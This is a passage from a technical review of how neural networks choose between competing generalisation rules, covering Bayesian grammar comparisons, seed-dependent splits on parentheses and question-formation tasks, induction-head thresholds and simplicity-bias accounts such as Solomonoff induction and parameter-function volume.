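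To make this precise, they adopted a method that Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier had used in 2011 to study how children might learn grammar. It ranks each grammar G by its posterior probability given the data D,

p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) · p(G).

The likelihood p(D | G) is higher when the grammar fits the data more closely, and the prior p(G) is higher when the grammar is simpler.

A grammar here is a set of rules for rewriting symbols. Some symbols, called nonterminals, stand for phrases or other intermediate steps. The rest stand for categories of word, such as singular noun. The prior multiplies the probabilities of all the choices that define the grammar:

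p(G) = p(|V|) · ∏ₖ [ p(Pₖ) · p(θₖ) · ∏ᵢ p(Rₖ,ᵢ) ].

Here |V| is the number of nonterminals, Pₖ is the number of rules for rewriting the k-th nonterminal, θₖ is the set of probabilities of those rules, and Rₖ,ᵢ is what the i-th rule produces. In the main analysis, each additional nonterminal halves p(|V|), and each additional rule for a nonterminal halves p(Pₖ).

The team wrote two kinds of grammar for simple agreement. The hierarchical grammar is context-free, so a rule can split a phrase into two smaller phrases, and each verb agrees with its subject. The linear grammar is regular, so it produces a sentence from left to right, one word category at a time, and each verb agrees with the most recent noun. For comparison, they added two extreme grammars, a flat one that lists every sentence type and a one-state one that allows any category to follow any other.

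A sentence type is a sequence of categories, such as a determiner followed by a singular noun and an intransitive verb. In the large version, the hierarchical and linear grammars each generate 180 types, including types with relative clauses, and share 120. In the small version, they each generate 18 and share 12. The training data came only from the shared types, which fit both rules. The table gives natural logarithms, so values closer to zero are better.

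| Sentence types | Grammar | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 |
| 120 | Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 |
| 120 | One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 |
| 120 | Flat | −4567 | −574 | −5141 |
| 12 | One-state | −51 | −121 | −172 |
| 12 | Hierarchical | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| 12 | Linear | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| 12 | Flat | −281 | −30 | −311 |

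With 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar has the highest posterior probability. It fits the data slightly worse than the linear grammar but is much simpler, with 38 rules instead of 63. With 12 types, the one-state grammar has the highest. Six-layer language models trained on 50,000 sentences from each set gave results consistent with this. Models trained on the 120 types chose the hierarchically correct main verb almost every time, while those trained on the 12 types did so only about half the time, which shows no preference for either rule.

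The result held for all 49 combinations of prior settings the team tried. They also used a search procedure that merged nonterminals wherever this improved the posterior. For 120 types, merging reduced the hierarchical grammar's lead from 229 to 67. (According to the paper's text, the merged hierarchical grammar has the lower posterior, but its table shows the higher one, −984 against −1051.) For 12 types, the merged context-free grammar scored higher than the one-state grammar, but it no longer followed the hierarchical rule.

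A more serious difficulty is that the calculation counts each sentence type once, following Perfors and colleagues, whereas the network trained on about 400 sentences of each type. Repeating the data multiplies the log-likelihood but leaves the prior unchanged. The linear grammar fits better than the hierarchical grammar by 23, but its prior is worse by 252, so it would score higher overall with about eleven copies of each type. With 400 copies, the flat grammar, which lists the sentence types, would win. An ideal learner that counted every sentence would therefore memorise the list, which the Transformer did not do, so the two agree only if each type is counted once.

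Ahuja and colleagues describe their result as a correlation and do not claim that the networks contain such grammars. The result comes from only two data sets, and on the smaller one the behaviour also depended on depth, with two-layer networks following the linear rule. The analysis does not explain why the other training objectives failed, because the posterior depends only on the data and the grammars, and the team did not make an equivalent comparison for a network that predicts only part of the text.

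### What a stated preference has to specify

Petty and Frank's Transformers preferred the linear rule, while most of Murty and colleagues' six-layer language models preferred the hierarchical rule by the end of training, though not near the beginning. Neither preference is a property of the Transformer architecture. A usable claim about which rule Transformers prefer must specify at least the objective, the amount of training, the depth, any pretraining and the task. It must also include the distribution of results across random seeds, since *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports that language models trained on the question task split into two groups.

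In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025), an ordinary Transformer seems to prefer the linear rule for English questions when the experimenters score whole outputs, but the hierarchical rule when they score only part of each. The same kind of network prefers the hierarchical rule for German questions and passives, but the linear rule for a version of the tense task.

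The pruning results make it less clear what it means for a network to "prefer" a rule. A network whose answers follow the hierarchical rule can still contain the attention heads needed for the linear rule, so its output shows which rule currently dominates but not all the rules it has learned.

### Why these results do not carry back to one example

The networks in the one-example experiments were single-layer seq2seq models trained for 3,000 updates. The Transformers that learned the hierarchical rule for English questions without pretraining were deeper and trained for up to 300,000 updates, and most of them also learned to predict their inputs. Even Kharitonov and Chaabouni's decoder-only variant learned to predict only outputs, so it lacked the input-prediction objective that led to the hierarchical rule for English.

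Changing the objective might not help much on the counting task, where the training data is a single pair of strings. A language model would also learn to predict the input, but it would learn only that every input has exactly l a's. The English sentences contain recurring phrases, agreement and many combinations of the same words, so a network can learn about structure by predicting them, then use it for questions. Hierarchical behaviour on the English task is therefore weaker evidence of an inherent bias than behaviour on the counting task.

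The delay in generalisation is also hard to compare between the two settings. The linear subnetwork for questions appeared after about 6,000 updates, twice as many as the 2020 networks received, but the 2020 networks used different learning rates and saw the same examples at every update. Training them longer on the four strings might change the rule they learn or might have no effect.

Finally, the hierarchical rules differ, since the one for strings requires only finding the midpoint, with no grouping into clauses. A network could learn either rule without the other, so success on English questions does not predict what a Transformer will answer for abaaa.

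## Depth, data and seed: why similar models follow different rules

Murty and colleagues' language models of the same depth followed the hierarchical rule for English questions with some seeds but not with others. Other researchers have since trained dozens or hundreds of copies of a network to find out how often each rule appears and what makes it more or less likely.

### What an average over seeds hides

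When half the copies of a network follow one rule and half follow another, their average score looks like guessing, so the split is visible only in the individual scores. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes earlier studies in which copies of one design all got more than 99% of familiar test items right. In the most variable case, their accuracy on unfamiliar items ranged from close to 0% to over 90%.

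A split between seeds can also distort comparisons between networks of different sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* treats the scores across seeds as a mixture of successful and failing runs. As networks grow, the share of successful runs can rise gradually, and the mean score rises with it, but the most common outcome (the mode) jumps from failure to success once most runs succeed.

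A single run, or the mean of a few, is likely to be close to the mode. In a three-seed experiment, all three runs fail 51% of the time if 20% of seeds succeed, and all three succeed 51% of the time if 80% do. An experimenter could easily conclude that a larger network had suddenly acquired an ability when only its chance of success had risen. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports this pattern on an addition task, where the mode rose sharply at a certain width or depth while the mean changed more smoothly.

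### Parentheses that fit two rules

English sentences contain many clues to structure, which makes a split between seeds hard to trace to a cause. A team of researchers therefore trained 270 small Transformers on a simpler task, accepting or rejecting strings of 2 to 40 parentheses. For a string of length n, let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among its first j symbols. The equal-count rule accepts the string if

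o(n) = c(n).

The nesting rule accepts it if

o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The held-out strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but were not properly nested. The table also includes a third rule, which accepts any string that starts with an opening parenthesis.

| String | Where such strings occur | Equal count | Nesting | First symbol |
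|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | training | accept | accept | accept |
| `((()` | training | reject | reject | accept |
| `))()` | training | reject | reject | reject |
| `())(()` | held out | accept | reject | accept |
| `))((` | held out | accept | reject | reject |

Every string is either nested, equal in count but not nested, or unequal in count, so a network that classifies all three kinds correctly computes nesting, whatever method it uses. Correct answers on the 2020 test, which used strings such as aabaa, did not guarantee that a network had learned the intended rule, so the least-frequent-symbol rule went unnoticed.

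The researchers analysed networks that got at least 99% of familiar strings right. A network that follows the nesting rule rejects every held-out string and scores 100%, while one that follows the equal-count rule accepts them all and scores 0%. The first-symbol rule scores about 55%, because about 55% of these strings start with a closing parenthesis. There were 90 Transformers at each depth.

| Layers | Equal count on every held-out string | First symbol | Nesting on at least 90% of held-out strings |
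|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

Only three of the 270 networks rejected every held-out string, so most of those that leaned toward nesting only approximated it.

The first-symbol rule does not fit the training data, since it accepts `((()`. The 18 networks that used it on held-out strings must have relied on something else for the training strings. This resembles the A B B answers to *thrice*, which also appeared only on new inputs. A test limited to rules that fit the training data would have missed the first-symbol rule, and a score of 55% would have looked like guessing. The researchers recognised the rule because the 18 networks gave nearly identical answers to individual strings.

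### Depth, weight decay and the LSTMs

All 18 first-symbol networks came from the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. With weight decay, every one-layer network learned the equal-count rule. Most one-layer networks appeared to go through a first-symbol stage during training, and the researchers think that weight decay removes what remains of that stage. Weight decay also made two-layer networks more consistent, and with weight decay set to 0.01, all of them leaned toward nesting.

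Adding a third layer did not strengthen the preference. Three-layer networks varied the most. Their most common outcome was close to the equal-count rule, and 20 of them scored below 10%. Murty and colleagues also found that intermediate depths worked best, though for much larger networks on a different task. The number of attention heads had no significant effect on the parentheses task.

A single layer can easily compute the equal-count rule. If attention weights every symbol in the string equally, the average gives the proportion of opening parentheses, and the network only has to check whether this is one half. To check nesting, the network must make the same comparison at every position, then search for a position where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones so far. A second layer can do this search using proportions computed in the first. Consistent with this, the researchers found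 no heads that tracked nesting in the first layer of any network.

Each setting used five sets of initial weights and three orders of the training data. The two sources of randomness had similar effects, and changing just one could shift a network's score on held-out strings by more than 90 percentage points.

The researchers also trained LSTMs on the same strings. Every LSTM that learned the familiar strings scored above 60% on the held-out ones, so they all followed the nesting rule more closely than the equal-count rule. The researchers take this as confirmation that LSTMs are inherently hierarchical, but McCoy and colleagues' LSTMs nearly always followed the linear rule on the question and tense tasks.

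Counting could explain both results. An LSTM can check the nesting rule without grouping symbols into phrases. It adds one for each opening parenthesis and subtracts one for each closing one, and the string breaks the rule as soon as the total falls below zero. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the same kind of counter helps an LSTM track position in a sentence, which favours the linear rule. Nobody has tested whether one mechanism causes both preferences. The comparison with Transformers is also confounded by model size, because the LSTMs had about 250,000 parameters and the largest Transformers had 153,000.

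### Forecasting the rule from familiar strings

The researchers also tried to predict each network's rule from its attention on familiar strings alone. They examined each head's attention from the end-of-string token.

Call a position violating if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to and including that point. In `())(()`, only the third position is violating. The researchers looked for two kinds of head:

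- A violation-detecting head attends mostly to violating positions.
- A sign-matching head attends to violating positions if the last position is violating, and to the other positions if it is not.

A head counted only if it showed its pattern on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Among the two- and three-layer Transformers with at least one such head, 96% rejected more than half of the held-out strings. However, 32% of the networks that rejected more than half had neither kind of head, so the heads don't identify every nesting network.

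The researchers then set some networks aside and forecast their rules from what they had learned about the rest. The table gives the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Basis of the forecast | Random networks set aside | One combination of depth and weight decay set aside |
|---|---|---|
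| Presence of either kind of head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A network's depth, width and weight decay predicted which rule it would follow better than its internals did, but only for familiar settings. They predicted almost nothing for a new combination of depth and weight decay, where attention was still a moderately good predictor.

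A head whose presence predicts that a network follows a rule does not necessarily help the network follow it. The researchers replaced every head's attention with equal weights over the preceding symbols. Networks with heads that detected violations on the held-out strings then followed the nesting rule less often. Networks with sign-matching heads followed it more often, so those heads had been making the networks less likely to follow the rule, even though their presence predicted it. This may be because the held-out strings all end with equal counts, so the last position is not a violation and a sign-matching head attends away from the positions that show the string is badly nested.

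The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Removing part of a network can therefore change which rule it follows on new data while barely affecting its accuracy on familiar data.

The researchers repeated the analysis on 79 six-layer language models that were trained to form English questions and differed essentially only in their seeds. In 59 of them, a head in the first three layers attended to the main auxiliary just before the question began. The presence of such a head predicted hierarchical behaviour with a score of 0.76 on the same scale. Flattening these heads' attention changed the average accuracy on withheld questions by less than one percentage point, so in these models the pattern had no measurable effect on use of the rule.

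### Which sentences favour the hierarchical rule

Different training sentences can also change how likely networks of the same design are to learn a given rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Tian Qin, Naomi Saphra and David Alvarez-Melis trained language models like those of Ahuja and colleagues, but with 50 seeds instead of five. They kept the ambiguous questions and varied the sentences that the network only had to copy.

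They compared two kinds of sentence. A centre-embedded sentence has a clause between the main subject and its verb, as in "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move". A right-branching sentence keeps the subject and verb together and puts the clause at the end, as in "my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

When the copying examples were all right-branching, or when there were none, no network learned the hierarchical rule, whatever its seed. When the copying examples were all centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Every network still got all the familiar kinds of question right.

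The team then mixed the two kinds, always with 50,000 questions and 50,000 sentences to copy. Making 1% of the copied sentences right-branching sharply reduced the median accuracy on withheld questions. With 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded sentences, the networks consistently scored 0%, which means they followed the linear rule. Removing the remaining centre-embedded sentences raised accuracy to about 25%, the level of random guessing.

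That last rise is not an improvement, because networks trained without any centre-embedded sentences followed neither rule on the withheld questions. They apparently needed to see a few such sentences before they could apply even the linear rule to them.

On the tense task, the team varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95%. The right-branching sentences here had a prepositional phrase after the subject, as in "the keys to the cabinets are here". With 5% centre-embedded sentences, models from most seeds scored below chance on right-branching test sentences where the two rules disagreed. As the share rose to 50%, models from most seeds came to follow the hierarchical rule on both kinds of sentence. Embedded clauses had a stronger effect when the main subject was also the subject of the inner verb, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinet", than when it was the object, as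 in "the keys that the bear uses".

The team describes centre-embedded sentences as more complex, but in the question task these sentences also contain agreement across a clause. The results therefore do not show what the network would prefer without that evidence.

### Runs that never settle

A final score can also be misleading because some networks keep changing their answers. The team measured accuracy on the withheld questions every 2,000 updates and calculated the average change between checkpoints,

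TV = (1 / |T|) · Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

where T is the set of checkpoints, Accₜ is the accuracy at checkpoint t, and TV stands for total variation. Over 300,000 updates there are about 150 checkpoints. A network that rises steadily from 0% to 100% has a TV of about 0.7 percentage points, while one that swings by 20 points between checkpoints has a TV of 20.

On the original question data, all the runs reached 0% accuracy on the withheld questions around when their training loss levelled off, so every run followed the linear rule for a time. Later, the runs diverged, and many had large swings in accuracy on these questions. Some were still unstable at the end, even though the learning rate had been falling. Accuracy on familiar questions stayed high and steady throughout.

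Every stable run ended with a score of 100% or 0%, whatever the mixture of sentences. The mixture changed how many runs became stable and which of the two rules they followed. Instability was most common when both kinds of sentence made up a substantial share of the copying examples. The split into two groups was clear only when the team excluded the unstable runs, whose final scores depended partly on when training happened to stop.

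This could explain the delay that Murty and colleagues observed. If the training data contain sentences that favour each rule, a network can follow the linear rule first and change later. When one kind of sentence dominated, the networks learned the rule it favoured without a gradual transition.

Variety also affected stability. The team counted the distinct grammatical structures, or syntax trees, among the copied sentences. Two sentences with different words have the same tree if their parts fit together in the same way. With only centre-embedded sentences to copy, there were three ranges:

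| Distinct trees | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Training was stable, but the networks did not follow one rule throughout |
| 5 to 20 | Accuracy swung during training and differed between seeds |
| 50 or more | Training was stable, and the networks followed the hierarchical rule |

The networks trained on a single tree structure applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with that structure or a similar one, but answered at random on sentences with very different structures. An average over all the withheld questions would hide this difference.

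When 99% of the copied sentences were right-branching, greater variety among the remaining 1% led the networks to follow the linear rule consistently, so variety did not in itself favour the hierarchical rule. In these experiments, the balance of sentence types determined which rule the networks learned, and variety determined whether they applied it to unfamiliar structures.

### A little data from a second rule

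Adding data can also affect whether a network learns any general rule. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on number sequences that each followed one of two rules. Both rules calculated the next number from the previous two, for instance by adding them and taking the remainder after division by 127. No label identified the rule, so the network had to infer it from the numbers.

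A network trained on 30% of the possible examples of the second rule alone could continue new sequences, but it lost this ability when the team added 5% of the first rule's examples. In another comparison, a network trained on 30% of the first rule's examples failed on new sequences but succeeded when the team added 50% of the second rule's examples.

These comparisons come from a single seed. Chen and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with four seeds when they varied the amount of data for one rule, but they plotted the mean and standard deviation, which can hide a split between seeds. The task also differs from the others here because the sequences determine the correct continuation, so a failure means the network did not generalise rather than that it chose a competing rule.

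### A threshold between position and copying

For one very simple network, theory can predict how much variety is enough. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a trigger token occurs twice. The network has to predict the token after the second trigger, which is always the same as the token after the first.

In the input "k m T p r s T", T is the trigger and the answer is p. The network can find the answer by looking for the earlier T and copying the next token, a mechanism called an induction head. It can also copy the token in the middle of the input, because in training the number of irrelevant tokens before the first T always equals the number between the answer and the second T. If that number is ℓ, the answer is in position ℓ + 2 and the input ends with the second T in position 2ℓ + 3.

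The rules disagree when the two gaps differ. For "k T p m r s T", copying gives p and the positional rule gives m. Kawata and colleagues call the positional rule a shortcut, although returning the middle symbol was the hierarchical rule in the 2020 string task. Whether a rule counts as the deeper one therefore depends on the task as well as the computation.

Variety in ℓ makes the positional rule harder to learn. Suppose ℓ has probability q_ℓ in the training data. Kawata and colleagues define the max-sum ratio as

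R = maxₗ (q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σₗ (q_ℓ / ℓ).

If every training string has the same ℓ, R = 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be any whole number from 3 to 8, R is about 0.27. Longer strings lower R further, even when the number of different lengths stays the same. For example, R is about 0.20 for ℓ from 10 to 15.

The ratio compares the strengths of two kinds of connection that form in the attention layer. Each value of ℓ strengthens a different positional connection, such as one from position 9 to position 5 when ℓ is 3. The strongest of these is roughly proportional to the largest q_ℓ / ℓ. But training strings of any length strengthen the same copying connection for a given trigger, so their contributions add up. The division by ℓ arises because attention starts out spread evenly over the string, so each position has a weaker effect in a longer string.

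If there are N different triggers, the examples are divided among N copying connections, while the positional connections are unaffected. The threshold for R in the theorem is therefore on the order of 1/N. When R is below a lower bound of that order, the network copies correctly for every combination of gaps that fits within its maximum length. When R is above an upper bound of the same order, the network fails on at least some strings with unequal gaps. The theorem doesn't establish what happens between the two bounds.

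More triggers therefore require more variety, but adding lengths is not always efficient. When all lengths are equally likely and the shortest ℓ is 1, the number of lengths has to grow exponentially with N. If the shortest ℓ is proportional to N, the number of lengths only has to grow in proportion to N. Longer strings take more computation, so the team also worked out which suitable distribution requires the least computation, measured by the average of ℓ². It uses lengths from 1 to N with probabilities proportional to ℓ, which makes every q_ℓ / ℓ the same and gives R = 1/N.

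The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- The network has one attention layer, and its weights start at zero.
- Training consists of one large gradient step for each of two weight matrices.
- Every token and position has its own separate coordinate in the input vector.
- Each input vector also contains the identity of the previous token. A Transformer would normally need another layer to obtain this.
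- There are few triggers relative to the size of the vocabulary, and the irrelevant tokens are never triggers.

The team proved the result for unlimited data and then for a sufficiently large finite sample. In experiments with the simple network, accuracy on strings with unequal gaps rose as the range of ℓ widened, and the range had to be wider when there were more triggers. A three-layer Transformer with standard training, which updates all weights together, showed the same trend but with a more gradual transition.

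The simple network always starts from zero, so it has no random initial weights. With enough data, the theorem predicts the same outcome for all runs on the same side of the threshold. It can explain how the training data favour copying or position, but not why two copies of a network trained on the same parentheses or sentences follow different rules.

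## Is the chosen rule the simplest one?

Kawata and colleagues' theorem predicts which rule one very simple network learns on one task. In 2020, Kharitonov and Chaabouni had already offered a much more general explanation. They concluded that a network trained on ambiguous data is more likely to follow the rule with the shorter description length, which they call the simplest one, and that this agrees with Solomonoff's theory of induction. Their training procedure didn't reward short descriptions, so any such preference would have to come from ordinary training.

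### Solomonoff's theory

Ray Solomonoff asked how an ideal predictor should continue a string. He considered every computer program, written as a string of bits, whose output begins with the data so far. He gave a program of k bits a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a continuation is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs that output it next.

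In the puzzle "3 → 6; 4 →", a program that doubles its input fits the data, and so does one that gives 6 for 3 and 7,381 for 4. The second program has to spell out an arbitrary number. If that makes it ten bits longer, it gets about a thousandth of the first program's weight. The predictor gives some weight to every program that fits, but much more weight to the short ones.

No algorithm can compute these probabilities exactly. They also depend on the programming language, though changing it alters the length of a string's shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. With a long string, the data outweigh this constant. With one short example, the constant can exceed the difference between any two sensible rules, so the most probable value of f(4) could be 6, 7 or 8, depending on the language.

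Kharitonov and Chaabouni in effect judge a rule's simplicity by using the network as the language for describing it. "Simplest" therefore means something different for each learner, and the claim that learners follow the simplest rule could be true by definition.

### How much of the agreement is built in

Kharitonov and Chaabouni point out that if Alice sends all of a rule's held-out answers in a single block, their description length is the trained network's total log loss on them. If the network gives rule A's answer a probability above one half on every held-out input, it must give rule B's answer a probability below one half wherever the two rules differ, so rule A necessarily has the shorter description. For example, if the rules differ on all twenty held-out inputs and the network gives each of A's answers a probability of 0.9, A's description takes 2.1 nats and B's takes at least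 46.

In this case, saying that the network follows the rule with the shorter description means little more than saying that it gives the answers it assigns the highest probability. The finding would not be evidence for Solomonoff's theory, because a network that preferred complicated rules would pass the same test.

The best reply is that the experiments used more than one block. With smaller blocks, the total also reflects how fast the network learns a rule. This can differ from how strongly it favours the rule at the start, as it did for the LSTM and the Transformer on the 1,000-symbol task. The finding that a network follows one rule and also learns it faster than the alternative could therefore have turned out otherwise.

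In at least one setting, the models more often learned the rule with the longer description. The ten-layer LSTMs without attention memorised more often than they counted, yet counting had the shorter average description (16.89 nats against 22.02). On the doubling task, they memorised slightly more often than they added, though adding had the shorter description (5.83 against 10.01). Neither difference in description length was statistically significant, and each rests on at most 20 runs.

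Using learning speed removes only part of the circularity. If a network already gives rule A's answers a probability of 0.9, it has almost nothing left to learn about A, and further examples of A will rarely make those answers less likely. The winning rule therefore still gets a short description because the network already favors it. Only the losing rule's description length provides much new information.

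### What an independent test would need

A proper test would measure the complexity of each rule before training, without relying on the predictions of the network under test. It would also need many pairs of rules, so that simplicity did not always coincide with some other property, such as closeness to the stored answer.

No single ranking of the rules by simplicity can predict what every network will learn, because networks trained on the same examples can learn different rules. This applies to the obvious ranking, by the length of a short computer program for each rule. After training on the same four strings, most CNNs returned the fifth symbol and most Transformers returned the rarest symbol. After training on the same forty a's, LSTMs counted and Transformers memorised. Even within one architecture, the favoured rule for strings of parentheses changed with depth and weight decay.

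Explaining the network's choice of rule by simplicity therefore requires a measure of simplicity that depends on the network but is not derived from its answers on the held-out inputs. Researchers have proposed two such measures.

### The share of weight settings that produce a rule

A network's weights determine the function it computes, and many different settings of the weights give the same function. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis call this mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). The probability that randomly chosen weights give a particular function depends on the volume of weight settings that produce it. They argue that this volume is far larger for simple functions than for complex ones. Training searches among weights, so it is more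 likely to end at a function with a large volume.

The argument for a simplicity bias draws on algorithmic information theory, which grew out of Solomonoff's work. If a map is simple to describe and favours some outputs (here, functions) over others, the highest probability an output can have falls exponentially with its complexity. This is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. The theory describes the form a bias would take, but does not prove that a given map is biased. Chris Mingard and colleagues develop this account in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They argue that the bias has to be very strong to matter, because the number of possible functions grows exponentially with complexity.

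Nobody seems to have measured these volumes for the 2020 networks. The simplified LSTM decoder from the discussion of counting allows a rough, illustrative calculation, though it doesn't establish anything about real LSTMs. If this decoder lowers its counter by one at each step, it produces αm + θ symbols, rounded to the nearest whole number, for an input of m a's. When the training data pairs l a's with l b's, the memorisation rule needs α near 0 and θ near l, and the count rule needs α near 1 and θ near 0.

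A setting follows one of these rules at every test length from l − 10 to l + 10 if

10 · |α − s| + |e| < ½,

where s is the rule's slope (0 or 1) and e is the error at the training length before rounding. For both rules, this region has an area of exactly 0.05. Raw volume therefore gives neither rule an advantage, and everything depends on how likely the initial weights are to fall in each region.

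Suppose α and θ start as independent normal variables with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The region for counting lies near the centre of the distribution, while the region for memorising lies about l away from the centre. Counting is about 1.6 times as probable as memorising when l is 10, and roughly 3,000 times as probable when l is 40. The LSTM results change in the same direction, with no runs counting perfectly at length 10 and nearly all doing so at length 40.

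The same calculation fails on the doubling task. Multiplying (α = 2, θ = 0) always lies closer to the centre than adding (α = 1, θ = l) for the lengths in the experiment, yet 95% of LSTMs without attention added when l was 10. The calculation's result also depends heavily on the assumed spread of the initial values. Measuring volumes in the actual networks would require sampling weights at random and keeping those that fit the training example. This is hard with a million weights because almost no random setting makes the network output exactly forty b's.

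### Sensitivity to single symbols

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), Satwik Bhattamishra, Arkil Patel and colleagues measure simplicity differently, by sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of positions where changing the symbol changes the answer. A constant function has a sensitivity of 0 at every string, and a function that copies the symbol in one position has a sensitivity of 1. A function that reports whether the number of b's is odd has the highest possible sensitivity, equal to the length of the string, because changing any symbol changes the answer. In their experiments, Transformers favoured functions of low average sensitivity more strongly than LSTMs did.

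This measure suits the hierarchical task, which has two input symbols and two possible answers. The values below are calculations for strings of nine symbols, the length used in training, not measurements from either paper. The middle symbol of these strings is also the fifth, so the hierarchical and linear rules give the same answer for every string.

| Rule | Sensitivity at aaaaaaaaa | Sensitivity at aaaabaaaa | Average over all 512 strings |
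|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (or fifth) symbol | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rarest symbol | 9 | 1 | 2.53 |

The rarest-symbol rule is highly sensitive at aaaaaaaaa because any single change creates a lone b, which becomes the answer. It is also sensitive when the two symbols are almost equally common. A learner that preferred low sensitivity should have chosen the fifth or the middle symbol, but Wilson and Frank's Transformers mostly chose the rarest.

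The strings that the networks were never given, such as those with four a's and five b's, do not account for this. Wilson and Frank's test included nine-symbol strings in which one symbol differed from the rest, with the differing symbol in each of the nine positions. A run that passed the test and had learned its training examples gave a for aaaaaaaaa and b for all nine strings that differ from it by one symbol, so its sensitivity at aaaaaaaaa was 9.

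Low sensitivity cannot by itself predict what the Transformer did here, though this result does not refute a tendency measured over many functions. One possible reason is that the measure treats all positions as equally easy to find, which they may not be for a Transformer with such small embeddings. Sensitivity also cannot distinguish the hierarchical rule from the linear one at other lengths, since each copies a single position.

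### A trade-off between loss and complexity

A more successful account of simplicity concerns a different choice between memorising and generalising. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to do in-context learning, which means working out a task from examples in the input without any change to the weights. Each training sequence came from one of D tasks, with D between 4 and 4,096. They compared every network with two ideal predictors, a memorising one that assumes a new sequence comes from one of the D training tasks and a generalising one that assumes it could come from any task of the same kind.

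| Setting | What the network sees | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | coloured balls drawn from one urn | averages the training urns, giving more weight to those that fit the draws | counts each colour so far and adds one to each count |
| Linear regression | pairs of inputs and noisy outputs of a linear function | averages the training functions in the same way | estimates a new function from the pairs alone |
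| Classification | noisy items with labels, then one item to label | compares the item with those stored from training | compares the item with the labelled ones in the sequence |

The networks behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalising one when trained on many. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalised at first but shifted to memorising with more training.

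To explain this, the team treats training as a comparison of two hypotheses by Bayes' rule, much as Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising after N training steps is

η = γ · N¹⁻ᵅ · ΔL − ln 2 · (K(M)ᵝ − K(G)ᵝ).

ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on sequences from the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. K(M) and K(G) are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. The constants α, β and γ have to be fitted. The power 1 − α makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of steps, which matches how neural networks' loss usually falls during training. The predicted output mixes the two predictors' outputs, with weight 1/(1 + e⁻η) on the memorising predictor and the rest on the generalising one.

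Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates. This favours the generalising predictor, because the memorising predictor has to store all D tasks and its complexity therefore grows with D. But the memorising predictor has the lower loss, which outweighs its complexity after enough training steps. The switch happens when η is zero, and the formula implies that it comes disproportionately later as D grows.

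Unlike the 2020 study, this one measured complexity separately from the networks. The team wrote a program for each predictor, added any stored data it needed, compressed the result with each of four standard tools, and used the smallest size as the predictor's complexity. They then fitted the three constants to 80% of the combinations of N and D and checked the formula on the rest.

The formula closely matched the networks' predictions. Averaged over variations in network width, sequence length and task size, it explained 97% of the variance in those predictions for linear regression. Its rank correlation with them was 0.97 for the urns, and it agreed with 92% of the networks' answers in classification. The predicted weight on memorising also correlated at 0.98 or higher with a separate measure of how close each network was to the memorising predictor. Wider networks memorised more and had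 lower fitted values of β, meaning that complexity counted for less.

Some of this success comes from choices that make the problem easier. Two predictors account for nearly all the behaviour in these settings, and the team left out the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network well. The formula also covers only sequences from the training tasks. In the longest runs, of up to ten million steps, the network switched to memorising later than predicted. The team regards the link between compressed program size and what a Transformer can easily compute as a crucial weakness.

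That link matters most for the one-example experiments. On the counting task, counting and memorising both fit the training pair perfectly, so ΔL is zero, longer training changes nothing, and only complexity separates the two. A program that memorises must contain the number l, which takes about two more bits for forty than for ten, while a program that counts stays the same length. This would favour counting after longer examples, which matches the LSTMs' behaviour, but the Transformer memorised at every length. The constant β changes how much weight complexity gets, but no positive value of β can reverse the order of two complexities, so the formula cannot predict both that an LSTM will count and that a Transformer will memorise after the same example.

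Wurgaft and colleagues' derivation suggests where the missing ingredient is. It starts from the total probability of all the weight settings that implement a predictor, which is the same quantity as Valle-Pérez and colleagues' volume. This probability can differ between architectures, but Wurgaft and colleagues then replace it with a quantity based on program length, which loses most of those differences.

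Other experiments show that a network can generalise where the ideal predictor for its training tasks would not. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on linear functions of ten variables. Each function corresponds to a direction, and the training functions came only from a spherical cap around one direction. Once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its centre, the networks did well on functions from the whole sphere, including those opposite the cap's centre. The ideal predictor cannot do this, because it gives functions outside the cap a probability of zero. A preference for simplicity could explain the result, since "any direction" is easier to state than "any direction within 120 degrees of this one". Goddard and colleagues leave open what prior would produce it.

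### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

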